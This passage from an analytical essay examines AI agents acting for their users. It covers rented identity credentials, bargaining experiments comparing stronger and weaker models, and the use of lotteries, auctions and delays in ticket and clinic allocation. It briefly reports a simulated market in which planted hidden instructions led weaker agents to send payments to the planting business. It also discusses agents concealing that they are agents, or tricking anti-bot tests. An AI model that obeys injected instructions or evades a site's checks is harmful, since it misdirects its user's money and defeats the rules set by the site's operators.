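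Porcelli (2026), in *Clear Human Web*, points out that someone who rents out her allowance gives up her own use of it. This keeps the rent up if she wants the allowance herself. But the rent depends on the people who care least about the allowance. A person who never goes to the theatre loses nothing by letting a stranger buy her ticket, and she may accept a few dollars.

AgentKit makes it easy for someone to lend her verified status to a stranger. She doesn't have to hand over her phone or her World ID. She only has to register the stranger's wallet once, as she would her own agent's. Porcelli says his own design can't distinguish a rented token from a delegated one, and the same appears to be true of AgentKit. Any system that lets people delegate to whatever software they like, without checking the purpose, will also let them rent out their verified status.

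Ruth might even rent out her unused allowance without noticing. An operator that controls the wallets of a million users could spend their unused allowances on errands for its other customers. She might be paid nothing, and the practice might be disclosed only in the terms of service. Ruth would not have asked for this, but the site would still receive a valid signature from a wallet she had registered.

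### What credentials have sold for

People were trading World's credentials within its first months. In May 2023, Gizmodo relayed a report by the Chinese outlet BlockBeats that buyers in China were paying as little as $30 for the iris data of people in countries including Cambodia and Kenya. The company replied that people were trading verified World IDs, not iris scans, and that the IDs went to an app on someone else's phone. That is just as bad for a per-person limit. Biometric Update noted that BlockBeats hadn't established whether the scans were genuine or had worked, and that the company had detected several hundred cases of fraud. About 1.7 million people had signed up by then, so the detected cases were well under 0.1% of sign-ups, though successful sales are hard to detect.

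More recent claims are more damaging to World, but the evidence for them is weaker. Crypto News Navigator's *WLD Scams Spike as Worldcoin Hits Twenty-Five Million* reports that in April 2026 the crypto investigator known as ZachXBT accused World of running a predatory scheme and pointed to platforms that sold verified accounts for as little as fifty cents. Nobody seems to have confirmed this independently, and it isn't clear that an account at that price would pass a check like Exa's. If it did, and Exa's allowance were worth $2 a month, the buyer would recover the fifty cents in about a week.

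People got around a per-person limit on Idena, a blockchain that tried to give each human one account. Idena had everyone take tests at the same time to prove they were human. Porcelli recounts that real people passed the tests, but "puppeteers" then rented the keys to their accounts and used them. By May 2022, 23 entities controlled at least about 40% of the accounts.

Pressure is harder to document than the sale of credentials, because a person acting under pressure still passes every check. An employer could require its staff to register the company's agents under their own World IDs. A man could register his agents under his wife's ID by making her hold her phone up to her face. Each registration would look like ordinary delegation, and unlike someone who rents out a credential, the victim might get nothing in return. Paying people to report rented credentials might expose some sellers,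 but it probably wouldn't help a woman who is afraid of her husband.

### How to raise the rent

Adler and colleagues anticipated theft and transfer, so they required that credentials expire or that holders regularly verify themselves again. If Ruth had to show her face once a month to keep an agent registered, a buyer would have to find her and pay her every month instead of just once. World could apply this to AgentBook, where a wallet currently needs to be registered only once, but honest users would then face more prompts.

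Testing everyone at the same time, which Douceur's computing puzzles required, also makes it harder for one person to pass a human test several times. A cheat can still hire stand-ins, as *Identity and Personhood in Digital Democracy* (2020) acknowledges, but must pay each of them for every round. Idena used simultaneous tests, and people who hired stand-ins there evidently earned enough in rewards to cover the wages.

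An issuer can also look for rented credentials and cancel them. If it catches a fraction q of them before the renter has used them, renting pays only when (1 − q)k(v − c) > r. For the theatre tickets, with a margin of $115 and a rent of $30, the issuer would have to catch about 74% of rented credentials in time to make renting unprofitable. That would be hard, because renting looks like delegation. Taking away the credentials of people caught lending them for years would help, because lenders would then want far more than $30, but it would be very harsh on someone who had been deceived or forced.

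The seller can often do more than the issuer by making a person's allowance worthless to anyone else. If a theatre prints the buyer's name on the ticket and checks it at the door, a reseller can't resell tickets bought under 50 borrowed names. Airlines already check passengers' names. This doesn't work for search results or computing time, which anyone can use, but those are also the easiest things for a service to sell at a modest price.

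New kinds of credential can make it easier again for one person to get extra identities. World plans to accept other proofs alongside the Orb, such as passports with chips, according to DefiLlama. That would let in people who live far from an Orb. But unless World can match an iris to a passport, Ruth might enrol once with each and count as two people. Porcelli gives a general rule for his own system: if a site accepts several issuers and issuer i gives each person kᵢ identities, one person can appear as up to Σkᵢ visitors. If a service accepts one credential per person from each of four issuers and offers three free uses per credential, one person can get twelve free uses. For most free trials, a small multiple like this seems tolerable.

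Porcelli would base the count on the digital identity wallets that EU countries must offer their residents by the end of 2026. A person's wallet would prove to an issuer that she holds a state identity document. The issuer would then give her a limited number of anonymous tokens, which she or a program acting for her could use at websites. Governments already keep registers of their citizens, so nobody would need to build a new one. Porcelli objects to another approach, which counts things like phone numbers and subscriptions, because he argues that an attacker pays no more for them than an ordinary user does.

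His proposal also has a loophole, which he acknowledges. The limit applies to the pseudonym that the wallet creates for an issuer, but current plans for the wallet let a user delete one pseudonym and create another. Someone could show the same document repeatedly and collect a new set of tokens each time. The proposal won't limit how many tokens each person can get until wallets restrict pseudonyms, and no released wallet does.

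### What the limit doesn't limit

A per-person limit could have stopped an owner on Moltbook from voting 1,000 times. It wouldn't have stopped people from posing as agents, the other problem that the World engineer says shaped AgentKit. A post that someone writes herself and signs with her agent's key still comes from a real person.

A limit per person also restricts how much each person gets, but not how fast or how well her agent uses it. A service can cap speed to some extent. In Porcelli's system, a person who can open N sessions, each lasting T minutes and allowing R requests a minute, can fetch at most N × R × T pages. With one session of 30 minutes at 60 requests a minute, that is 1,800 pages, whether she runs one agent or a hundred. This cap protects the site's servers, but it doesn't remove the advantage of a more skilful agent, which may find in three searches what another misses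 in thirty.

A limit on how many each person can buy also doesn't determine who gets something that runs out. World had about 36,000 verified people for each of its 500 hats. If a shop sold hats like these first come, first served instead of by lottery, an operator with a thousand customers could send all their agents in the first second and take all 500. Nobody would have exceeded the limit, because each hat would go to a different real person.

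## Does equal standing favour people with better agents?

Suppose a clinic gives cancelled appointments to whoever asks first. Ruth and Tom both send agents to look for one, and the clinic treats the agents exactly as it would treat Ruth and Tom, with a limit of one appointment each. Ruth's free agent checks the clinic's page once an hour. Tom pays for his, and it checks every minute. When an appointment comes up, Tom's agent will find it first about 99% of the time. (If one agent checks every a minutes and the other every b minutes, where b is longer and the checks aren't synchronized, the slower agent wins with probability a/2b, which here is 1 in 120.)

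Nobody has cheated, and the clinic has applied inherited standing correctly. But inherited standing only gives people the same permissions, and a permission is worth more to someone whose agent uses it better. People whose agents are faster, more skilled or better funded can still get nearly everything under a rule that treats every principal alike. Where people compete for the same thing, someone with a poor agent may get less than she would have if nobody had an agent.

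### Speed, skill and computing power

Speed matters most when a service handles requests in the order they arrive, but it can also matter where nobody intended it to. Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) describes a simulated market in which customers' agents dealt with businesses' agents to order meals or hire contractors. The customers' agents took the first offer they received in 60% to 100% of cases and hardly ever took the third. Answering first gave a business a 10- to 30-fold advantage. Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the strongest models in the study, took the first offer every time in some tests, so a customer couldn't avoid this problem just by using a better model.

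An agent's skill matters when it has to bargain, judge an offer or resist a trick. In the same simulated market, some businesses put false credentials or hidden instructions in their descriptions. Sonnet 4.5 was almost immune to these tricks. Weaker models, such as GPT-4o and a small Qwen model, often sent every payment to the business that had planted the instructions.

An agent may make worse decisions when it has to act faster. *Late but Valuable* (2026) reports tests in which a model had to decide whether to accept, reject or keep looking. It gave the best final answer in 668 of 1,200 cases when it could think first, and in 74 when it had to answer immediately. But a good answer is useless if it arrives after the deadline. So an agent that takes time to think suits someone choosing a pension but may do worse than a faster one in a ticket sale.

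More computing power lets an agent think longer, check more often or run several copies at once. The benefit depends heavily on the task. *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) compares models at different levels of effort and finds that each additional unit of computing improves accuracy by less than the last. Extra effort kept improving results in competition mathematics but added almost nothing on a test that relies more on recalling facts, and it sometimes made answers worse. Searching more widely can also do harm. In *Magentic Marketplace*, showing agents 100 search results instead of three left customers 4% worse off with GPT-4o and 65% worse off with Claude Sonnet 4. Tom's money therefore buys him a large advantage at the clinic, where his agent only has to check often, but perhaps not when both agents are choosing a restaurant.

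### What agents got for Anthropic's employees

The experiment closest to real life is Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026). In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 of the company's employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, and each got a budget of $100. Their agents then traded on the office's Slack, with no human involvement until people met to hand over the goods. In the market whose trades were carried out, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

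Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's best model. In the other two, each person had an equal chance of getting Opus or Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. People with Opus completed about two more deals than people with Haiku. For the same item, sellers with Opus got $2.68 more on average, and buyers with Opus paid $2.45 less. The average price was about $20, so having the weaker agent cost a user roughly an eighth of the price. The same broken folding bike sold for $65 when Opus represented the seller and $38 when Haiku did.

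Anthropic also reports that Opus sellers got an average of $24.18 from Haiku buyers and $18.63 from Opus buyers. The $5.55 gap is more than twice the $2.45 Anthropic estimates when it compares sales of the same item. The raw averages probably exaggerate the effect because the two groups of buyers bought different things.

The employees didn't reliably notice their disadvantage. They rated deals by the two models as about equally fair (4.05 and 4.06 on a seven-point scale where 4 is the fairest). They also ranked their results from all four markets without knowing which model had produced which. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the Opus result and 11 preferred the Haiku result. Chance could easily produce that split, but a test of 28 people could also miss a moderate preference. Ordinary customers would probably notice even less, because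 they would have no second result to compare with their own.

The participants were volunteers from an AI company who traded small items with colleagues, and Anthropic has since released stronger models. Because the assignment was random, this is still good evidence that a worse agent can cost its user money.

### Weak sellers and weak buyers

In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models haggle over cars, electronics and houses. Both agents knew the retail price, but only the seller's agent knew the wholesale cost. Compared with deals in which a strong model, DeepSeek-R1, acted for both sides, buyers with a weaker agent paid 1% to 2% more, and sellers with a weaker agent got about 9.5% less on average and 14% less in the worst case.

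Zhu and colleagues describe that second figure as a fall in what the seller earns, but they calculated it from sale prices, so the fall in profit would be larger. If a dealer buys a car for $18,000 and would normally sell it for $20,000, a 9.5% lower price cuts her profit from $2,000 to $100. The averages also come from only 39 negotiations. Because these included houses, the average price was about $1.4 million, so the results may be a poor guide to negotiations over headphones.

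Weak buyer agents probably lost less because they knew the retail price. Two strong agents settled only about 6% below it, so a buyer's agent that got no discount would have cost its user little. But some weak agents revealed a generous budget and then paid more than the retail price. One small model, Qwen2.5-7B, exceeded its user's budget in about 12% of cases.

Companies have since replaced all nine models, but *The Illusion of Rationality* (2025) reports that stronger agents still exploited weaker ones in tests of newer models. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) used models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba to run 9,840 negotiations over supply contracts. Against a buyer using GPT-5.2, a seller using the same model kept 62% of the gains from the deal, while a seller using the smaller GPT-5-mini kept 48%. Against a GPT-5.2 seller, a GPT-5.2 buyer got 38% and a GPT-5-mini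 buyer got 35%. Using the weaker model reduced a seller's share by 14 percentage points but a buyer's by only three.

In *Project Deal*, buyers with weak agents lost about as much as sellers with weak agents, perhaps because second-hand goods have no retail price to protect the buyer. If buyers do lose less than sellers in ordinary shops, a weak agent will harm people less when they buy groceries than when they sell their car or their freelance work.

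Paying for a company's best model doesn't guarantee a good negotiator, either. When the three companies' top models faced each other, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max kept only 27% of the gains as a seller, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro kept 48%. Making GPT-5.2 think harder sped up agreements but didn't change how the two sides split the gains.

In Liang and Xu's experiment, a free setting mattered more than the choice of model. They told each agent how much its side would lose from delay, and agents whose side supposedly had little to lose got much more. The main experimental conditions together explained only about 15% of the variation in the split, and patience accounted for 90% of that explained share. Someone who needs to sell her car by Friday is less patient than a dealer. She could tell her agent to bargain as if she weren't, and for moderately impatient sellers, this worked best with seven of the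 nine models. But each agent in the experiment accepted the other's stated patience as fact, which a dealer's agent would have no reason to do.

### Who writes the instructions

Two people with the same model can get different results because they instruct it differently. In *Agentic Interactions* (2026), Imas, Lee and Misra asked people to write instructions for agents that would negotiate over a used Toyota worth between $18,000 and $22,000. Participants could test their instructions as often as they liked, and earned more if their agents got better deals. The results varied at least as much as when people bargained with each other directly. Participants' characteristics, such as gender and personality, explained about 17% of the variation, even though the agents had no information about these characteristics. Using a better model made little difference.

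*Project Deal* found nearly the opposite. The model mattered, but employees who told their agents to bargain aggressively did no better than the rest. The difference may come from how people gave their instructions. The Toyota sellers and buyers wrote a whole strategy themselves, whereas Anthropic's employees talked to Claude for less than ten minutes and it helped turn their answers into instructions. If so, a good interview could remove much of the advantage of people who are skilled at directing software. But *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025), which describes a competition to write instructions for negotiating agents, suggests that some skill will still help. According to Liang and Xu, agents in that competition did better when they used warmer language, so the skill that helps may be different from telling an agent to be tough.

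### From worse deals to a more unequal society

Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Inequality*, argue that differences between agents could widen differences between people. They distinguish three such differences: whether someone has an agent, how good it is, and how many that person can run. They think this divide differs from earlier ones, such as who had a computer, because an agent acts for its user. Someone who can run a thousand agents has something closer to a staff than to a better tool. Those agents may also deal directly with the agents of people who have fewer or worse ones. If the people who gain from these dealings can then afford still better agents, their advantage will grow.

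The bargaining experiments support one step of this argument, that a worse agent can mean a worse deal. The claim about the number of agents rests mainly on technical tests, in which groups of agents often did better than one on hard tasks but gained much less when the agents were alike. Nobody has followed people for long enough to see whether early advantages grow. Sharp and colleagues acknowledge that automated negotiation and delegation on a large scale remain "novel and largely unmeasured", and they call for basic figures such as how agent use varies by income.

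Those figures matter because the experiments assigned agents to people. Anthropic in effect chose at random who got Haiku, which is a good way to measure the harm from having Haiku but can't show whether poorer people would end up with it. More money could even hurt a buyer. Zhu and colleagues found that agents with large budgets bargained less hard and got discounts up to nine percentage points smaller than agents with small budgets did.

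Richer people will plausibly have better agents, since operators charge more for better service. It is less clear how much this will add to existing inequality. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) leaves open whether the resulting inequality would be worse than present forms, and argues that agents could greatly reduce another inequality, the power of online platforms over their users.

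### "People already hire unequal lawyers"

People have always used representatives of unequal quality, and a court doesn't turn away Tom's lawyer because Ruth's is worse. Peyman Shahidi, an economist quoted in the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *How AI Agents for Commerce Could Shape Future Markets*, says that people use human intermediaries because they are cheaper than doing the job themselves, know more, or have done it many more times, and that agents serve the same purposes. People who bargain for themselves are unequal too, as the Toyota experiment showed. So differences in quality between agents aren't a sufficient reason by themselves to deny agents their principals' standing.

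But a good lawyer can take only so many cases, and she charges too much for small ones. Neither Ruth nor a hotel would hire a lawyer to argue about a $450 room. The hotel could use its best negotiating software for every room it sells, which would bring unequal representation into thousands of dealings where neither side used to have a representative. Ruth could also benefit, because a developer can copy its best agent for millions of customers.

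Lawyers also owe their clients loyalty and must meet professional standards, duties that software doesn't have. A client who hires a cheap lawyer usually knows it, whereas Anthropic's employees couldn't reliably tell which results came from the worse agent.

The law also sometimes limits the advantage of having a better lawyer. American states must provide a lawyer for a defendant who faces prison and can't afford one. California generally keeps lawyers out of its small claims courts so that people can settle minor disputes without them. The comparison with lawyers therefore supports generally allowing agents, with exceptions where the stakes are very high or where representatives would complicate a simple procedure.

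### Will cheap agents narrow the gap?

Most people never had a broker or an assistant. Suppose Tom's assistant used to get him a hotel room for $400, while Ruth, who had no assistant, paid $450. If their agents now get the room for $390 and $410, Ruth saves $40 and the gap shrinks from $50 to $20. Tom still pays less, but it would be odd to take Ruth's agent away for the sake of equality.

Liang and Xu's experiments show that a cheap agent can at least avoid most loss-making contracts if it reasons before it answers. GPT-4o-mini, an older model that doesn't reason first, was involved in such contracts in 36% of negotiations. Gemini 2.5 Flash does reason, and its rate was 3%, though Liang and Xu put it in the same lowest tier. The middle and top tiers had rates of 0.6% and zero.

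Improving everyone's agent by the same amount may not bring people any closer to equality, because how two agents split a gain depends on the difference between them. GPT-5-mini is far better than the models Zhu and colleagues called weak, but it still lost to GPT-5.2. The person with the worst agent will make fewer disastrous purchases, but may still lose every contest with someone whose agent is better.

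People also have to be willing to use the agents they have. *Choose Your Agent* (2026) describes an experiment in which 243 people bargained in groups of three and could use AI as an adviser, a coach or a delegate that acted for them. The groups gained significantly more in total only when they could use a delegate. Only 19% of participants preferred the delegate, and 44% preferred the adviser, whose suggestions they often changed or ignored.

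The evidence from 2026 on the price and spread of good agents is mixed. Muse topped the download charts in September, so at least one capable agent reached a mass audience quickly. But OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet only for Pro subscribers, and agents accounted for a tiny fraction of Uber's orders at Halloween. AFAR's small flight test suggests that agents from two very large companies can differ a good deal. None of this shows whether people who never had a representative are getting a good one. Cheap agents clearly could narrow the gap, but nobody has yet shown that they are doing so.

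Businesses will also respond to agents. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), in *The Coasean Singularity?*, expect agents to make it easier to search and make contracts, but also to bring congestion and deliberately confusing prices. They consider the net effect on welfare an open question. If shops make prices so confusing that only a good agent can work out what something costs, people without an agent will be worse off than they are now.

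### Who gains from a ban?

Banning agents could worsen the inequality between people by leaving agents only to those who ignore the ban. Whether this happens depends on how many people evade the ban.

Suppose a theatre has ten cheap seats, one per person, and 100 people want them. Half have fast agents. If the theatre allows agents, the people who have them get all the seats, with a 1 in 5 chance each, and everyone else has no chance. Now suppose the theatre bans agents but four people use theirs anyway. Those four get seats, and the other 96 people compete by hand for the remaining six, with a 1 in 16 chance each. The ban has raised the cheats' chances from 1 in 5 to a certainty, but it has also given the fifty people without agents a chance they didn't have before. If ten people evade the ban, they get every seat. The people without agents then gain nothing from the ban, and the agent owners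 who obey it lose their 1 in 5 chance.

A ban on agents in ticket sales can help people who don't have one, but only if fewer people evade the ban than there are seats. A popular sale might have 500 seats and 100,000 people trying to buy them, so the ban would fail if one in 200 evaded it. Nobody knows how many would, but websites already have trouble telling customers from their agents. Evasion is much easier to detect in an exam room, where the examiner can see everyone's desk.

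Banning customers' agents is usually a bad way to protect the weaker party in bargaining. A shop could still use its own agent, and the customer would have to face it alone. Even a poor agent might help the customer, though it would be wise to give it a spending limit it can't override.

### When Tom's agent costs Ruth something

One useful test is whether Ruth would do better if the service turned away Tom's agent. She wouldn't if both were buying kettles at a listed price from a full warehouse. Tom's agent may find a cheaper shop, but his saving takes nothing from her. The same is true when people pay bills, read their own records or cancel subscriptions. Unequal agents are no reason to deny anyone inherited standing in these cases.

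She usually wouldn't gain either if Tom's agent couldn't haggle with a hotel, because the hotel would keep the money. She might gain a little if the hotel had been raising its prices to pay for the discounts that good agents win, but she would gain more from having a better agent herself.

Ruth may well get a better deal on Tom's old bike if he can't use his agent. But a fair rule would have to bar hers too, and the Toyota experiment gives little reason to expect two people bargaining in person to reach a more equal result. If both know they are using agents and either can walk away, the objection is too weak to justify a ban. It is stronger if Tom is under pressure to sell and has no other buyer.

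A better agent doesn't give a person extra votes in a poll, although it may follow their wishes more closely when it casts their one vote. It would give them an unfair advantage in an essay competition, but the judges already have a better reason to exclude agents. The competition, like a driving test, is meant to test the person's own ability.

The objection does defeat simple inheritance at the clinic. Patients need appointments and there are too few, so every one that Tom's agent gets is one that Ruth can't have. Someone without an agent, who might once have got an appointment by luck, now has almost no chance. The clinic can't justify this by saying that it treats all patients and their agents alike, because its rule rewards something unrelated to who needs a doctor. The rule already had that fault before agents existed, when it favoured patients with desk jobs, who could keep refreshing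 the page, over bus drivers. A short delay or a lottery might remove the advantage without turning away anybody's agent.

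## Should rules hold agents back, or change the contest for everyone?

The clinic could make Tom's agent wait an hour before it claims a cancelled appointment. That would help Ruth only if the clinic could tell that an agent had sent Tom's request. It could instead collect requests all day and draw a name each evening, so it wouldn't matter who or what had sent them. Ruth's free agent checks the page once an hour, and it loses to Tom's agent about 99% of the time when appointments go to whoever claims them first. With a daily draw, it would miss out only when an appointment came up shortly before the deadline, about one time in 48.

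### What the handicaps cost

Sites can admit agents on worse terms than people in several ways. The table shows what Ruth would lose under each handicap if she had sent her agent on an honest errand.

| Handicap | Cost to an honest user | Must the site recognize the agent? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Delay | Little for a kettle, but she loses anything that sells out while her agent waits | Yes |
| Lower rate limit | Little if she wants one price, more if she wants to compare fifty | Yes, unless the same limit applies to everyone |
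| Fee | The fee itself, which weighs most on people who are poor or can't manage without an agent | Yes |
| Label | Nothing directly, but the site can use the label to refuse her or charge her more | Yes, because an agent can leave the label off |
| Human confirmation | Her attention, and the whole purchase if she is asleep | Not if everyone has to confirm |

An agent that passes for a person avoids any delay, fee or label imposed on agents, so these rules place the greatest burden on people whose agents disclose that they are agents.

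A rate limit that applies to everyone avoids this problem. The New York Stock Exchange once limited each person to one order for automatic execution every 30 seconds. If the clinic let each patient check for appointments once an hour, by hand or by agent, Tom's expensive agent would do no better than Ruth's free one. The clinic would only need to identify the patient, who logs in anyway.

A site can also require a fingerprint from every buyer. This helps prevent unwanted purchases, but it does little to reduce an agent's speed advantage. Tom's agent could fill in the form in two seconds and alert him on his phone, and he could confirm while someone without an agent was still typing her address.

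### A thousand tickets

Suppose a theatre has 1,000 tickets, one per person, and 20,000 verified people want them, 1,000 of whom use fast agents. If the theatre sells to whoever asks first, the agent users can take every ticket. If it holds a lottery with one entry per person, everyone has a 5% chance, and the agent users can expect about 50 tickets between them.

The theatre might instead keep the race and ban agents. If 800 of the agent users obey and 200 hide their agents, those 200 still get a ticket each, and the other 19,800 people compete by hand for the remaining 800 tickets.

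| How the theatre sells | Chance with a fast agent | Chance without one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Race, agents allowed | 100% | 0% |
| Race, agents banned, 200 people hide theirs | 100% | About 4% |
| Lottery, one entry each | 5% | 5% |

As with the ten cheap seats, the ban gives people without agents a small chance but rewards those who evade it. The chance of success falls from 100% to 4% for the 800 people who obey the ban and does not change for the 200 who cheat.

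The ban also leaves most of the reward for speed in place. If a ticket is worth $120 more than its price, raising a buyer's chance of getting it from 4% to 100% is worth about $115. If the theatre caught one hidden agent in ten and cancelled the order, it would also have to fine the user more than $1,000 to make hiding the agent unprofitable, and theatres usually can't impose such a fine on customers. In the lottery, hiding an agent gains the user nothing.

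A lottery still needs a per-person limit. Someone who controls 20 credentials has 20 entries and can expect to win one ticket, and some people will rent credentials if they can. The theatre also has to decide whether the limit applies to each night or to the whole run. If a show runs for ten nights with a separate draw for each, and Ruth enters one draw while Tom's agent enters all ten, she has a 5% chance of seeing the show and he has about 40%. Limiting each person to one entry for the whole run would remove his advantage.

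Agents could also fill lotteries with people who barely want to win. Entering takes an agent no effort, so 60,000 people might enter instead of 20,000, and everyone's chance would fall to 1.7%. The theatre could discourage this by printing winners' names on the tickets and charging their cards automatically.

A drawback of lotteries is that the fan who would have stayed up all night gets the same chance as someone who is mildly curious. A race used to reward keenness to some extent, but it does this much less well once an agent can wait all night for anybody.

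### Bids instead of speed

A theatre that wants tickets to go to the people who value them most could take sealed bids. Everyone submits one bid by Friday without seeing the others, the 1,000 highest bidders win, and they all pay the amount of the highest losing bid. Suppose Ruth bids $120, which is what a ticket is worth to her, and the highest losing bid is $90. She pays $90. A bid of $100 would have got her the same ticket at the same price, and a bid of $80 would have lost it. A cleverer agent couldn't improve on her result, because she can't do better than bid what the ticket is worth to her.

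If the winners paid their own bids instead, bidders would try to guess the lowest amount that would win, and a better agent would help again. Either kind of auction also favours people with money, so the theatre might prefer a lottery.

Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, proposed something similar for financial exchanges, where firms spend heavily to trade slightly faster than their rivals. Suppose a dealer has offered shares at $10.00 and news makes them worth $10.05. The dealer tries to withdraw the offer while several fast traders try to buy at the old price. The exchange handles messages one at a time, in the order they arrive, so a trader can profit from being a few millionths of a second faster. Budish and colleagues found that competition had raised the speed needed to exploit these opportunities but hadn't made them smaller or rarer.

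They would have the exchange collect orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and then hold an auction with one price for all trades. As *A Theory of Stock Exchange Competition and Innovation* (2020) explains, the interval gives the dealer time to withdraw her old offer, and the auction makes the price of any trades reflect the news. If she leaves the offer in, the fast traders have to outbid one another, which pushes the price towards $10.05. Speed still helps when the news arrives just before the interval ends, but a trader who is a tenth of a millisecond faster than the dealer has that advantage for only a thousandth of each interval.

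A ticket resale site could hold auctions like this too, though it would need a much longer interval. A tenth of a second is enough for trading firms' computers, but a day would be more sensible if the site wants to include people who bid by hand around their jobs.

Exchanges have had little reason to adopt the idea, because they earn money by selling faster connections. Taiwan's stock exchange switched from holding auctions every few seconds to continuous trading in 2020.

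### What a delay for everyone does

IEX, an American stock exchange, sends all incoming orders through 44 miles of coiled optical fibre to delay them by 350 microseconds (millionths of a second), as IEX's *Innovation* describes. Price data from other exchanges arrives without the delay.

The delay mainly protects people who use pegged orders, whose price automatically follows the best price on the wider market. Suppose a pension fund has a pegged order to buy shares, currently at $10.00, and the market price drops to $9.99. A fast trader who sees the drop first wants to sell to the fund at $10.00. While the trader's order travels through the coil, IEX receives the new price and lowers the fund's order to $9.99.

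An investor who has publicly offered to buy at a fixed price gets no such help, because IEX doesn't change that price for her. Weisberger, of the data company Markit, made this criticism in Markets Media's *Markit's Weisberger IEX Speedbump Won't Solve Latency Arb*. The finance professor Pete Kyle, quoted by the University of Maryland's Robert H. Smith School of Business (2016), notes that a uniform delay preserves the incentive to be faster than the next trader. If every order takes 350 microseconds longer, the orders arrive in the same sequence as before. He thinks batch auctions would do more to make the competition fair. According to the research firm Greenwich Associates, critics have also disputed that the delay is uniform, with an argument based on the hidden orders that make up most of IEX's trading.

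The evidence on whether the design works is fairly positive. A study by Edwin Hu, an economist at the Securities and Exchange Commission, found that the gap between buying and selling prices narrowed when shares began trading on IEX as an exchange, according to Greenwich Associates. *Order Protection through Delayed Messaging* (Aldrich and Friedman, 2018) reports a more mixed result from a model in which a delay can lower the cost of trading but typically raises the cost of queuing, since traders still compete for an early place in line.

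A uniform delay would not change who wins the theatre's race, because Tom's agent would still be first after everyone had waited. A random delay would work much better. Suppose the theatre delays each request by a random time of up to ten minutes, and Tom's request for the last ticket arrives ten seconds before Ruth's. Ruth would still get the ticket about 48% of the time, so the race would be close to a lottery. The theatre would have to count only one request per person, or Tom's agent could send fifty and use the one with the shortest delay.

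Some exchanges have considered delaying orders that might take an outdated offer, while letting dealers withdraw their offers at once. Because the delay depends on what an order does, the exchange doesn't need to know who is fast. A clinic could similarly process cancellations immediately but hold claims until the evening draw.

### A law against bots that catches people

The United States tried to stop automated ticket buying with the Better Online Ticket Sales Act of 2016, or BOTS Act. The Act makes it illegal to get around technology that ticket sellers use to enforce purchase limits or "to maintain the integrity of posted online ticket purchasing order rules". It also restricts the resale of tickets obtained this way.

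For years the government hardly used the Act. The first cases came in January 2021, against three New York brokers who had allegedly bought tens of thousands of tickets with automated software. According to the FTC, they agreed to a judgment of more than $31 million but had to pay only $3.7 million because they couldn't afford the rest. When the agency sued the Maryland broker Key Investment Group in August 2025, the National Consumers League noted that this was only the second time the Act had been enforced in nearly a decade.

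The FTC alleges that Key Investment Group bought at least 379,776 tickets in 14 months for nearly $57 million (*FTC sues ticket reseller, saying it illegally exceeded purchase limits*, The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, 2025). The court's opinion puts the figure at more than 107,265 for the same period. In one example, the company used 49 accounts to buy 273 tickets to a Taylor Swift concert with a limit of six per buyer. The company asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that it didn't use bots.

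In April 2026 the U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland allowed *Federal Trade Commission v. Key Investment Group LLC* (2026) to continue. The Act applies to "any person", and the word "bot" doesn't appear in its operative text. The judge noted that people working together could do the same harm as bots. Two senators, one of whom had drafted the Act, told the court that the root problem was scalpers who didn't play by the rules. The ruling doesn't establish that the company broke the law.

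Two later cases also involve large human workforces. The FTC alleged that Elite Events, which settled in 2026, employed hundreds of people, many of them abroad, to buy tickets under false names or through its employees' accounts. In October 2026 the government sued REPS & Company, a San Diego broker that allegedly spent over $1.3 billion on more than 18.5 million tickets. ConsumerAffairs' *FTC sues ticket broker for allegedly violating purchase limits* reports that most of the workers who operated its accounts were in the Philippines. New Santa Ana's *Feds sue So. California ticket broker over alleged $120.8M ticket resale scheme* notes that no court has ruled on these allegations.

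REPS allegedly used about 1,300 accounts to buy 7,624 tickets to one Beyoncé concert, an average of just under six per account. According to EURweb's *Beyoncé Fans Targeted in Alleged $120M Ticket Resale Scheme, According to Feds*, each worker ran an average of 19 accounts. If that average held for this concert, about 68 people were behind the 1,300 accounts. With a limit of six tickets per person instead of per account, they could have bought about 410. If the limit had applied to the principal they were all buying for, REPS could have bought only six. Even a perfectly enforced ban on software wouldn't have stopped purchases that workers made by hand.

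The Act has probably not deterred brokers much. REPS's alleged purchases began in January 2022, a year after the first penalties, and continued until October 2025. Elite Events agreed to a penalty of more than $10.7 million, but it will pay $300,000, less than 3%, unless it turns out to have lied about its finances. Enforcement has recently increased, and the FTC (2026) told the Senate it would keep putting resources into enforcing the Act. It is too early to tell whether this has made tickets easier to get.

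Ticket sellers may also lack the incentive to enforce their own limits. In September 2025 the FTC sued Ticketmaster and its parent, Live Nation. TicketNews' *FTC Sues Ticketmaster, Says Company Turned a Blind Eye to Bots* (2025) reports that an internal review had found five brokers with 6,345 accounts and 246,407 tickets, and that one executive wrote that ignoring brokers who broke the limits was deliberate policy. The FTC says Ticketmaster could collect fees three times on one ticket: from the broker at purchase, from the broker again at resale, and from the fan.

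A judge ruled in September 2026 that Ticketmaster must face the FTC's ticket resale lawsuit (Houghton, 2026, *Ticketmaster Must Face FTC Ticket Resale Lawsuit Judge Rules*). Live Nation replied that the FTC was distorting the BOTS Act and punishing Ticketmaster for what scalpers had done (Houghton, 2026, *Live Nation filing calls FTC suit "perversion" of Bots Act*). The companies and the FTC were still arguing over this in November (Bolado, 2026, *FTC Says Live Nation Can't Duck Suit By Blaming Scalpers*). Whoever wins, a rule that relies on a seller to detect bots will work badly if the seller earns money from them.

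None of these cases involves an agent buying a single ticket for its own user. If Ruth's agent stays within the posted limit, it isn't doing what the brokers did. But if it tricks a test meant to keep software out of the queue, it may be circumventing a measure that protects the order of sale, and Ruth or the operator could be liable. That would be harsh for somebody who bought one ticket. A lottery would avoid the problem because there would be no queue to protect.

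### When the contest is meant to test a person

Online poker sites have a good reason to ban bots, just as driving examiners have a good reason to test the driver. Drawing the winner at random would remove the bots' advantage, but it would also destroy the game, because people play partly to find out who is better.

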